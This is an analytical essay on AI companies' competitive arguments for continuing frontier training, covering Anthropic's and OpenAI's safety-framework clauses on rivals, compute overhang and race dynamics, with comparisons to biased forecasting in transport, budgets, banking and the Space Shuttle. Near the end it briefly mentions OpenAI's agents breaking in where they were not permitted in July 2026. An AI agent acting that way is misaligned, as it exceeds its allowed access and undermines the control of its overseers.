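A company that stops training gives its competitors time to catch up. If they are less careful, stopping could make the world more dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all allowed for this possibility in their safety frameworks, and the argument for going ahead runs roughly as follows:

1. Others will soon build comparable models whatever we do.
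2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. Being at the frontier lets us reduce the risk from everyone's models.
4. So going ahead lowers the total risk.

Amodei used part of this argument in September 2026, when he wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In his November essay, he described the theory behind Anthropic's founding, that a careful company could make the total risk lower than it would be without that company.

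Each premise is at least partly a forecast.

| Premise | What kind of claim it is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Others will soon build comparable models whatever we do | A forecast, including of what rivals would do if we held back | A leader holds back and no comparable model appears in the predicted time |
| They will be less careful | Partly an observation of rivals' present safeguards, partly a forecast | When the rivals' models arrive, outside testers find their safeguards just as good |
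| Being at the frontier lets us reduce the risk from everyone's models | Partly history, partly a forecast | Rivals ignore the leader's safety practices, or would have copied them from a company slightly behind |

The conclusion also holds only if the leader reduces the risk from other companies' models by more than its own model adds, an assumption that companies seldom state.

When a company predicts that rivals will go ahead "whatever we do", those last three words are the hardest part to test. Leading companies nearly always go ahead, so there is little evidence of what rivals would do if the leader stopped.

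### A decision that depends on one probability

Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, is deciding whether to build a new model. It thinks the model would have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming year. A rival's comparable model would have a 5 percent chance if Larkfield held back, but only 3 percent if Larkfield were at the frontier, sharing its safety methods and pressing for better rules. Let p be the probability that a rival builds such a model within the year. These risks are small enough to add together, so the total in percentage points is

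1 + 3p if Larkfield goes ahead, and 5p if it holds back.

Going ahead is safer when 1 + 3p < 5p, which means when p is above 0.5.

| Chance that a rival follows within a year | Total risk if Larkfield goes ahead | Total risk if it holds back | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.5% | Hold back |
| 40% | 2.2% | 2.0% | Hold back |
| 60% | 2.8% | 3.0% | Go ahead |
| 90% | 3.7% | 4.5% | Go ahead |

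The decision changes as the estimated probability of a rival rises from 40 to 60 percent, although Larkfield's own model is the same. A manager who wants to launch could argue for 60 percent and would be hard to prove wrong, since a rival might or might not appear under either estimate. A small error near the point where the decision changes does little harm. If the true probability is 40 percent, going ahead adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk. But if Larkfield assumes 90 percent and the true probability is 10 percent, going ahead more than doubles the total risk.

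The result is just as sensitive to how much Larkfield would reduce the rival's risk. If its presence at the frontier would cut that risk from 5 percent to 4 percent instead of 3 percent, going ahead would not be safer even if a rival were certain to follow.

So far the example has assumed that the rival is equally likely to build whether or not Larkfield goes ahead. Suppose instead that the probability is 90 percent if Larkfield goes ahead and 60 percent if it holds back. The total risk is then 3.7 percent for going ahead and 3.0 percent for holding back, so Larkfield should hold back. But Larkfield may know only that rivals followed nine of its last ten launches. If it uses 90 percent for both cases, it will put the risk of holding back at 4.5 percent and go ahead.

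### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an escape clause, and GovAI traces how it became broader. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act in that case.

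Before version 3.0, Anthropic's default was strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Its default is now a more modest set, which it will maintain regardless of what competitors do. It commits to stronger safeguards only if competitors have them or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So it changed its policy partly because of a forecast, for which it gave no date or probability.

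A second reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious defect in a warning system, and Anthropic deserves some credit for pointing it out.

GovAI considers three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would give it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. GovAI prefers the last option because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep.

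That seems right but incomplete, because the new policy does not remove the incentive to understate marginal risk. Anthropic can still cite marginal risk as a reason to go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high. GovAI also acknowledges a drawback to dropping the promise, since a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act. If the company declares the risk unacceptable in a published report but carries on, the report is unlikely to have the same effect.

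### Who has to prove what about competitors

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

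Under these rules, uncertainty about rivals favors going ahead. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a competitor will soon have a comparable model. Under the previous policy, that estimate would hardly have shown that the competitor was about to pass a threshold, so Anthropic would have had to keep its strong safeguards. Now, with the same estimate, Anthropic has no duty to delay because it lacks clear evidence that it is alone in having such a model.

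Clear evidence will also be hard to get, because companies keep their training runs secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies and will have to use its judgment. The duty to delay is easier to end than to begin, because it begins only with clear evidence but ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The promise to match careful competitors has a different weakness. It applies only if "all" the relevant competitors have a convincing safety argument, so one without such an argument releases Anthropic from the promise. If there were five competitors, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of having a convincing argument, the chance that all five had one would be only 33 percent.

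thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noticed that the appendix leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with worse safeguards and no significant lead. thezvi presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. The company does say it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. There is also a reasonable case for leaving this situation open, since a promise to pause whenever a reckless rival was close behind could hand that rival the lead. But it means that the rival argument is strongest in exactly the situation where Anthropic has promised least.

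Anthropic does make the argument harder to use. If it judges the risk from the industry's models to be high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is low, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how much the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Normally they only hear about it after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

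The extra approval is a useful check, but the officer also decides how to interpret the policy, and so would probably decide whether marginal risk had played a major role. Anthropic also doesn't have to tell the board how likely it thinks a rival is to follow, or by when. The trustees could therefore approve a decision like Larkfield's without knowing whether it was based on a 40 percent chance that a rival would follow or a 60 percent chance.

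### OpenAI's clause waits for something to happen

OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a clause on rivals, but it depends on what a rival has done, not on a forecast. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

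OpenAI bears the burden of proof when it wants to relax its safeguards, which is a better arrangement than Anthropic's. An outsider could also check whether the rival's model exists. OpenAI still has to make one forecast, that weaker safeguards would add little harm. And the requirement to stay more protective than a rival is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique of the framework, was more favorable to the clause. It welcomed the promise to disclose any change and suggested that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But it expressed no confidence that the company would stay more protective than its rival.

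Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, though less conspicuously. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The three conditions do not apply to this judgment, and OpenAI does not promise to say how much baseline risk mattered. A competitor's dangerous model could make the same safeguards look more adequate without any formal change in the requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but its planned rewrite of the framework could change either provision.

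Google DeepMind made a looser reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, warning that its decision to adopt the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not say how it would find out what the others were doing, or promise to stay ahead of them.

### The argument from unused computing power

OpenAI once had another reason not to wait that did not depend on rivals. In February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman argued that building advanced AI sooner would probably make its later progress slower and safer, because less unused computing power would have built up. Suppose researchers discover how to build a very capable AI when the world has a million suitable chips. If they discover it some years later, when there are 20 million, they can run 20 times as many copies at once, and society has to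 deal with a sudden jump instead of a gradual rise.

The argument assumes that the supply of chips will grow at about the same rate whether or not the company goes ahead. But successful AI models increase demand for chips, and OpenAI became one of the largest customers. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a joint venture that planned to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. That November, Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

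This spending does not flatly contradict the 2023 argument, since no surplus builds up if OpenAI always uses every chip it buys. But the more chips there are, the more companies can use at once to exploit a later discovery, and the larger the surplus if they ever have to pause. The 2023 argument was at most a reason to build while hardware was scarce, and OpenAI has since helped make hardware plentiful.

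### Do race forecasts make themselves true?

Suppose two companies would each slow down if they were at least 60 percent sure the other would too. If both put the chance at 50 percent, both go ahead, and each can cite the other's decision as proof that its forecast was right. If both had put it at 70 percent, both would have slowed down, and that forecast would have looked right too.

Critics think something like this is happening in AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive called for slowing it down.

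A leader can also speed up its rivals directly. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. If the complaint is correct, some of the rivals' progress depends on what American companies release, so it is not quite true that they will build comparable models whatever the leader does.

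Anthropic drew a different but compatible conclusion and called for tighter export controls. Distillation is a better reason to limit a model's release than to stop training it, because outsiders can't easily copy the outputs of a model they can't use.

Competitors can also copy a company's policies. According to GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first, and some of them may now use version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own. If they do, Anthropic's prediction that rivals will be less careful will become more accurate partly because Anthropic acted on it.

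Anthropic's defenders have a good reply to some of this. Many companies and at least two governments want advanced AI, and one company's restraint would not change that. Amodei also argues that a leader can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice at Anthropic to give that reason to the companies they turned down. By his account, once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

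The 11 frameworks are probably the best public evidence for this kind of influence, and Amodei's story about recruits is plausible but hard to check. He adds that the effect is stronger for a leading company but still exists to some extent for others. That matters for the premise about being at the frontier, because only the extra influence from leading can justify the extra risk of building the most capable model. A company that could have nearly as much influence while a few months behind has a much weaker case for being first.

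Events in autumn 2026 suggest that rivals' behavior can change, at least in part. Amodei's September plan asks companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favorably. A favorable response is easy to give and doesn't show what they will do. Still, a company that treats its competitors as certain to race should explain why it gives no weight to their public support for slowing down.

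### How close are the rivals?

Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart supports the prediction that others will follow. The record on hacking ability roughly fits his remark, since OpenAI's alarm about Astra came four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The companies used different tests, so those four months are only a loose measure of the gap.

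If the gap is that small, a company that stopped alone for a year would almost certainly lose its lead. But the same evidence is a weak objection to a short delay. A company with a four-month lead could stop for six weeks and lose only about a third of it, even if its rivals continued at full speed. The November 2026 training delay suggests that Anthropic also considers a delay of this length acceptable.

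When the gap is small, a rival is nearly certain to follow, so the choice depends more on how dangerous the rival's model would be and how much the leader can do about it. The Future of Life Institute graded OpenAI level with Anthropic on safety, so the nearest rival is not obviously reckless. The institute graded xAI and Meta lower, so the argument for going ahead is stronger if one of them would be the first to catch up.

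American companies could avoid much of this problem by slowing down together, and their main rival would then be China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much computing power. Parrack assumes that slower development would be safer and asks whether the United States could slow down given competition from China.

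One leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, by Parrack's estimate, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, speed in this estimate grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The American company could then halve the computing power it spends on research and still be about a third faster:

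1.9 × √0.5 ≈ 1.3.

This leaves considerable room to slow down if the estimate is about right and export controls hold. Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might not slow progress much overall, because failed training runs and forced pauses have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

The greatest threat to the American lead may be that rivals copy or steal American companies' own work. Parrack warns that China could take much or all of the lead overnight by distilling American models, or by stealing their weights or the algorithms behind them. Time spent on security would help against theft, while racing ahead would only give a thief a better model to steal.

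The value of the lead is also disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear, for example, how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. If Chinese leaders feared that outcome enough to speed up, an American company racing to stay ahead would make its own forecast about China more accurate.

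## What happens in other fields when the forecaster wants the project?

Like AI companies, organizations in other fields forecast the results of things they already want to do. Cities predict how many passengers a new railway will carry, finance ministries predict the deficits their own budgets will leave, and banks recommend shares they have just helped a client to sell. Researchers in these fields can compare hundreds of forecasts with what happened later, and they have found that the errors usually favor the forecaster's plans. The reason is much harder to establish, because honest and dishonest forecasters can make the same errors.

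### Railways, roads and tunnels

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. It used the estimates available at the time of the decision to build and adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects, and the average project cost 28 percent more than estimated. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

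The researchers used every project for which they could get reliable figures, so the sample was not random. They think this made the overruns look smaller than they are, since managers with bad records have a reason to withhold their data.

In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), the same researchers examined traffic forecasts for 27 rail projects and 183 road projects. The average rail line carried 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast in its first year, or 40 percent fewer including two unusual German lines. Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20 percent, but some were too high and others too low, and the average road carried slightly more traffic than forecast.

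Rail and road forecasters both have to guess how people will travel years from now, so if difficulty were the only problem, both sets of forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. But rail promoters compete harder for money, so an optimistic forecast is worth more to them. Most American highway funds, for example, are distributed by formula, while rail projects compete for grants.

Some forecasters have described how they produced such forecasts. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on transit projects in the United States. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, many told Wachs that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts to please a local politician. An article in TR News, a transport research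 magazine, explains that forecasters can make an apparently objective computer model predict more passengers by assuming that downtown employment will jump or that car ownership will grow slowly.

A biased forecast may have had no influence on the decision. According to *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters* (Brinkman, 2003), scholars had convincing evidence 30 years earlier that local officials use biased travel forecasts to justify decisions made for other, unstated reasons.

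### Budgets and the effect of a rule

Every government has to make a budget whether or not the outlook is good, so budget forecasts are a useful comparison. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, studied official forecasts in 33 countries, most of them European. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. They also overestimated economic growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same periods.

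Errors naturally get larger as forecasters look further ahead, but uncertainty alone would not make forecasts consistently too high or too low. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. A budget forecast is also partly a target, and a finance minister might set an ambitious one in the hope of restraining colleagues' spending. That cannot easily explain optimistic growth forecasts, since ministers cannot directly set the growth rate.

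The bias was worse in booms, especially in countries with a rule against large deficits. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. For every 1 percent that output was above its long-run trend, three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by a further 0.3 percent of GDP across all the countries, and by about 0.5 percent in the countries under the pact. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most euro countries whose deficits broke the limit still predicted, every year until the crisis of 2010, that future deficits would be back under it. A government could appear to comply by changing its forecast, which was easier than raising taxes.

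Frankel also looked at the five years before countries joined the euro, when admission depended on their actual deficits. Their growth forecasts were still too optimistic, but he found no such bias in their budget forecasts. This suggests that governments forecast their budgets more carefully when they were judged on the results.

Official budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average. Canada's government may have been trying to avoid missing its balanced-budget target. Chile, which keeps politicians out of its forecasting, showed no optimistic bias even in booms.

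### Banks that recommend their clients' shares

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank, the lead underwriter, manages the sale for a fee. The bank also employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. These analysts ought to know the new company unusually well, because their bank has just spent months examining it. They also have a reason to praise it, because the bank hopes to manage the company's next share sale. An internal Morgan Stanley memo reported in 1992 set out the policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients."

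*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) examined 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, and the 214 "buy" recommendations that analysts made on them within a year. Shares recommended by the lead underwriter did 5.3 percent worse on average over the next twelve months than those of companies of similar size, despite any inside knowledge the underwriter had. Shares recommended by other banks did 13.1 percent better than those of companies of similar size.

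Michaely and Womack tested whether the underwriters simply had worse analysts by comparing each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. For 12 of the 14 main banks, the recommended shares did better when the company was another bank's client. If each bank had been equally likely to do better with either group, a result at least that lopsided would have come up about once in 150 tries. Differences in skill between banks can't explain the gap, because the same banks made both sets of recommendations.

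The timing is suspicious too. In the 30 trading days before a recommendation, shares had typically fallen by 1.6 percent relative to similar companies if the recommendation came from their own underwriter, but had risen by 4.1 percent if it came from another bank. This is consistent with underwriters trying to prop up clients whose shares were doing badly. But an analyst who sincerely thought a share was worth $18 would also have more reason to recommend it if the price fell to $14.

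### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle is a closer parallel to AI, because the forecasts concerned a catastrophe that had not yet happened. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident of January 1986, which killed all seven crew members. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

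The Shuttle flew 135 times in all, and NASA lost two orbiters. The chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39 percent if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's estimate was closer to management's than to Marshall's. These differences are consistent with people giving lower estimates of risk when they have a stake in the answer, but four estimates are too few to prove that this was the cause.

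NASA also relaxed its safety rules as flights went on. The rubber seals in the booster rockets were not supposed to erode at all, but on an earlier flight hot gas had eroded one a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that any erosion meant the design had failed in a way nobody understood, so the erosion might be much worse next time.

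The standards for the engines changed in a similar way. At first, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the time NASA wanted to certify. Later, NASA allowed certain turbine blades to run for up to 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found cracks in one set. Some then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman wrote that officials had changed the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights could still leave on time.

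Feynman did not find this everywhere at NASA. A separate group tested the Shuttle's flight software the way a hostile customer would, and he rated that work very highly. He offered two explanations for the managers' estimate. They may have wanted to reassure the government so that it kept paying, or sincerely believed the number.

### Four ways to make the same error

People who deliberately misstate a forecast know a better number than the one they report. Wachs's planners did this. A low estimate can help win approval now, and the overrun appears years later, when the city has already built half the railway. Some forecasters told Wachs that they had kept estimates low to save public money, because contractors would spend whatever the budget allowed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that false estimates waste money, since they can get the wrong project built.

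A forecaster who errs through wishful thinking, or motivated reasoning, believes the mistaken forecast. In an experiment in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both could earn money by accurately predicting what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs predicted higher awards than the defendants. The gap was much smaller when people learned their role only after reading the file, which suggests that having a stake in the answer changed how the others read the evidence. Staff who assess a new model also know which answer their company hopes for before they see the test results, although a safety review is very different from a laboratory game.

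People can also be too optimistic about a plan without having anyone to persuade. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel, a story that Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell. Members wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar projects had fared. The expert realized that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly worse than average. They carried on and finished eight years later. The expert had known the relevant facts all along but had not thought to use them while he was imagining the steps of his own project. (Forecasting from similar past projects is now a standard remedy.)

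Finally, even when every estimate is honest and unbiased, picking the option with the highest estimate can introduce a bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a city is choosing among three equally good projects. It estimates the value of each, with independent errors that follow a bell curve around zero, and builds the one with the highest estimate. How much, on average, will it overestimate that project's value?

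Measure the errors in standard deviations. With only two projects, the higher error equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average is zero in the long run and the typical distance is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the higher error is about 0.56. With three projects there are three possible pairs. The highest error is the larger one in two of those pairs, and the middle error is the larger one in the remaining pair. So if one adds up the larger error from each pair,

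2 × highest + middle = 3 × 0.56 on average.

The middle error is zero on average, which gives

highest = 3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85.

If each project is really worth $100 million and the estimates have a standard deviation of $20 million, the winner will look as if it is worth about $117 million on average. The city will be disappointed even though nobody misled it. The same arithmetic applies to the company in the first section that cites the lowest of five risk estimates, but the city is choosing the project that looks most valuable, as any sensible buyer would, rather than looking for a convenient number.

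The effect shrinks when one project really is better than the others, because it will usually win on merit. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average overestimate at 0.54 standard deviations if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 if they are three apart. They had originally published 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the effect is more persistent than they first thought.

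### Were the transport forecasters lying?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that many of the underestimates were deliberate. They wrote in their abstract that error cannot explain the underestimates and that the best explanation is "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying", though they concede in the text that they have no final proof. They argue that honest errors would include overestimates too and would shrink as forecasters gained experience. They also find it hard to believe that a whole profession could stay naively optimistic for 70 years.

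One criticism of how Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns concerns their baseline, the estimate at the time of the decision. Engineers refine an estimate as the design becomes more detailed, so this early one is bound to be rough, and it may be unfair to judge forecasters by it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that it was the estimate the decision-makers had, and that later estimates could not have informed the decision.

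They are right about this if the aim is to judge the decision. A later baseline can hide the most important error. In *Political Aspects of Forecasting*, Wachs (2009) notes that the forecast for the largest contract on the new eastern span of San Francisco's Bay Bridge was $1.6 billion in 2001, but the only bid, in 2004, was $5.4 billion. Measuring the overrun from the bid would miss that entire increase.

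Critics also blame cost overruns on changes of scope. When Los Angeles built its Blue Line, it added safer street crossings, better sidewalks and fences that were not in the original estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters routinely leave out safety and environmental costs that they will have to pay eventually, and then add them gradually. That is a good answer where the additions were foreseeable, but a city council can also change its mind after approving a project, and then the forecaster has neither lied nor made a mistake. The average overrun does not show how often each of these happened.

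The dispute lasted years and became heated. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) cites two later contributions by Flyvbjerg and about a dozen colleagues, one with "Fake News" in its title.

Selection is a more serious problem for the charge of lying than either objection. Honest errors average zero across all estimates, but the study includes only projects that were built. Suppose governments always chose whichever of two equally good projects looked cheaper, and the errors in honest estimates had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. The chosen projects would then cost about 27 percent more than estimated, with a standard deviation of 39 points, close to the study's actual figures of 28 percent and 39 points.

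The size of the average overrun therefore cannot by itself show that anyone acted in bad faith. The difference between rail and road cannot show it either, because rail projects that compete harder for money also go through more selection. Selection may still not be the explanation. Real choices are rarely as even as those in the calculation, which predicts overruns in 75 percent of projects when the true figure is 86 percent.

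The lack of improvement over 70 years is better evidence. Selection continues no matter how experienced forecasters are, but they could have learned to add an allowance for it. If a profession has known about a large average overrun for decades and hasn't corrected for it, it probably has little reason to want to. That falls short of lying, although the public gets the same misleading number.

### Telling the causes apart

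The four causes can produce the same average error, but they predict different results when a researcher looks beyond it.

| What to check | Deliberate misstatement | Wishful thinking | Ordinary overoptimism | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's private estimate | Less favorable than the published one | Same as the published one | Same as the published one | Same as the published one |
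| A fresh estimate by someone with no stake | Less biased | Less biased | Still biased if they look only at the plan | Unbiased |
| Forecasts for the options that lost | Too favorable | Too favorable | Too favorable | Too unfavorable on average |
| Forecasts when accuracy is rewarded | Much less biased | May stay biased | May stay biased | No change |

Wachs's interviews are the best evidence that some forecasters lied, and they come closest to checking what forecasters privately estimated. But the interviews covered few projects, and Wachs acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation given for errors in rail traffic forecasts. Project managers gave some of these explanations and researchers gave others, but the data do not show who gave which.

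Michaely and Womack's comparison of each bank with itself shows that the relationship with the client mattered, but not whether the analysts knew they were biased. There may also have been selection, with companies choosing the bank that sincerely valued them most highly. Michaely and Womack surveyed 26 finance professionals, and 23 of them blamed a conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The bankers' answers are some evidence of a conflict because they went against the bankers' own interest. But the survey offered only two explanations, a deliberately lower standard for clients or an honest winner's curse, so respondents could not answer that analysts had convinced themselves of their biased views.

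Budget forecasts are the most useful evidence for ruling out selection between projects as the cause of the bias, because Frankel's sample was not limited to governments that had won a competition with the most optimistic forecast. Some ministers may have picked the most convenient of several forecasts, but that is itself a form of bias. The bias also changed with the rules, which ordinary overoptimism would not explain. Incentives therefore seem to have distorted the forecasts, whether or not the officials noticed.

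A forecast is wrong by the same amount for the people who rely on it whether the error comes from lying or wishful thinking. The difference matters more when choosing a remedy, because penalties and public records can deter liars but may do little about forecasters who believe what they are writing.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

An AI company resembles a rail promoter in some important ways. It makes its own risk forecast and benefits if the result is reassuring. A new model brings in revenue and speeds up research as soon as customers and staff can use it, while the harm may come later and mostly to other people. An employee who thinks the world is safer with this company in the lead can also make an excuse similar to the one Wachs heard from planners, that a convenient number serves the public.

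Frankel found that euro governments made more optimistic forecasts when doing so let them stay within a deficit rule. This supports GovAI's worry that burdensome thresholds in safety frameworks discourage honest warnings. A strict threshold may still be worth having, but the company it binds should not be the only one to judge whether it has been crossed.

The turbine blade case Feynman describes is uncomfortably similar to Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its threshold for automated research. Both organizations had sensible arguments for a change that made it easier to continue, and both made it after seeing worrying results. But NASA was relaxing a limit on hardware that had already cracked, while Anthropic was redefining an early warning.

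The argument about scope will come up in AI too, when a model does something dangerous with tools that users connected to it after the tests. Sometimes this will be a fair defense, but companies can foresee that tools will improve, just as railway promoters can foresee the need for safe crossings.

Selection can also work between companies. Suppose three companies honestly estimate the risk of a new kind of model, and each will build it only if its own estimate is low enough. The company whose error makes the risk look lowest is the most likely to go ahead. The risk estimates the public sees for the models that get built will then be too low on average, even though no company has done anything wrong.

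There are also large differences, most obviously the lack of data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had 258 projects, whereas a frontier company releases a few major models a year and publishes few forecasts precise enough to score. This problem may not last long for predictions of capability. If a company's next six forecasts all missed in the same direction, luck would be a poor explanation, because unbiased and independent forecasts would do that only one time in 32.

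Forecasts of catastrophe may go untested indefinitely. A railway always has a final cost to compare with the forecast, but nobody has yet observed the kind of AI catastrophe that the companies' frameworks are meant to prevent. Feynman argued that if the chance of failure is not tiny, there will be troubles and near failures along the way, and that engineers should treat them as warnings even when the flight ends well. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are a reasonable equivalent, because they did not cause a catastrophe but the agents were not supposed to break in at all.

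The direction in which an AI company would like its forecasts to err is also less clear. A rail promoter wants high passenger numbers and low costs, and can overstate the first and understate the second without contradiction. An AI company wants investors to expect a very capable model and regulators to expect a safe one, but the same abilities often make a model both valuable and dangerous. A company that has already built its safeguards may even gain from announcing that it needs them. The transport studies therefore give some reason to expect an AI company's forecasts to lean toward its plans, but they don't show by how much, so the 28 percent figure shouldn't be used to correct AI forecasts.

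Unlike most rail promoters, AI companies also employ people who are afraid of what they are building. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI research, and some of them may lean toward high estimates of risk. This could balance the pressure from people who want to launch. But NASA also had worried engineers, and their managers used a different number even though the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100 was roughly right.

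## How accurate have AI forecasts been, and do the errors favor the companies?

The few AI forecasts that can be scored vary widely in accuracy, depending on what was being predicted. Developers can predict some properties of a model very well before training it, but people inside and outside the companies have badly misjudged others.

### Why loss is easier to predict than ability

As developers use more computing power, pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text) usually falls along a smooth curve of roughly this form:

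L = a · C^(−b) + c.

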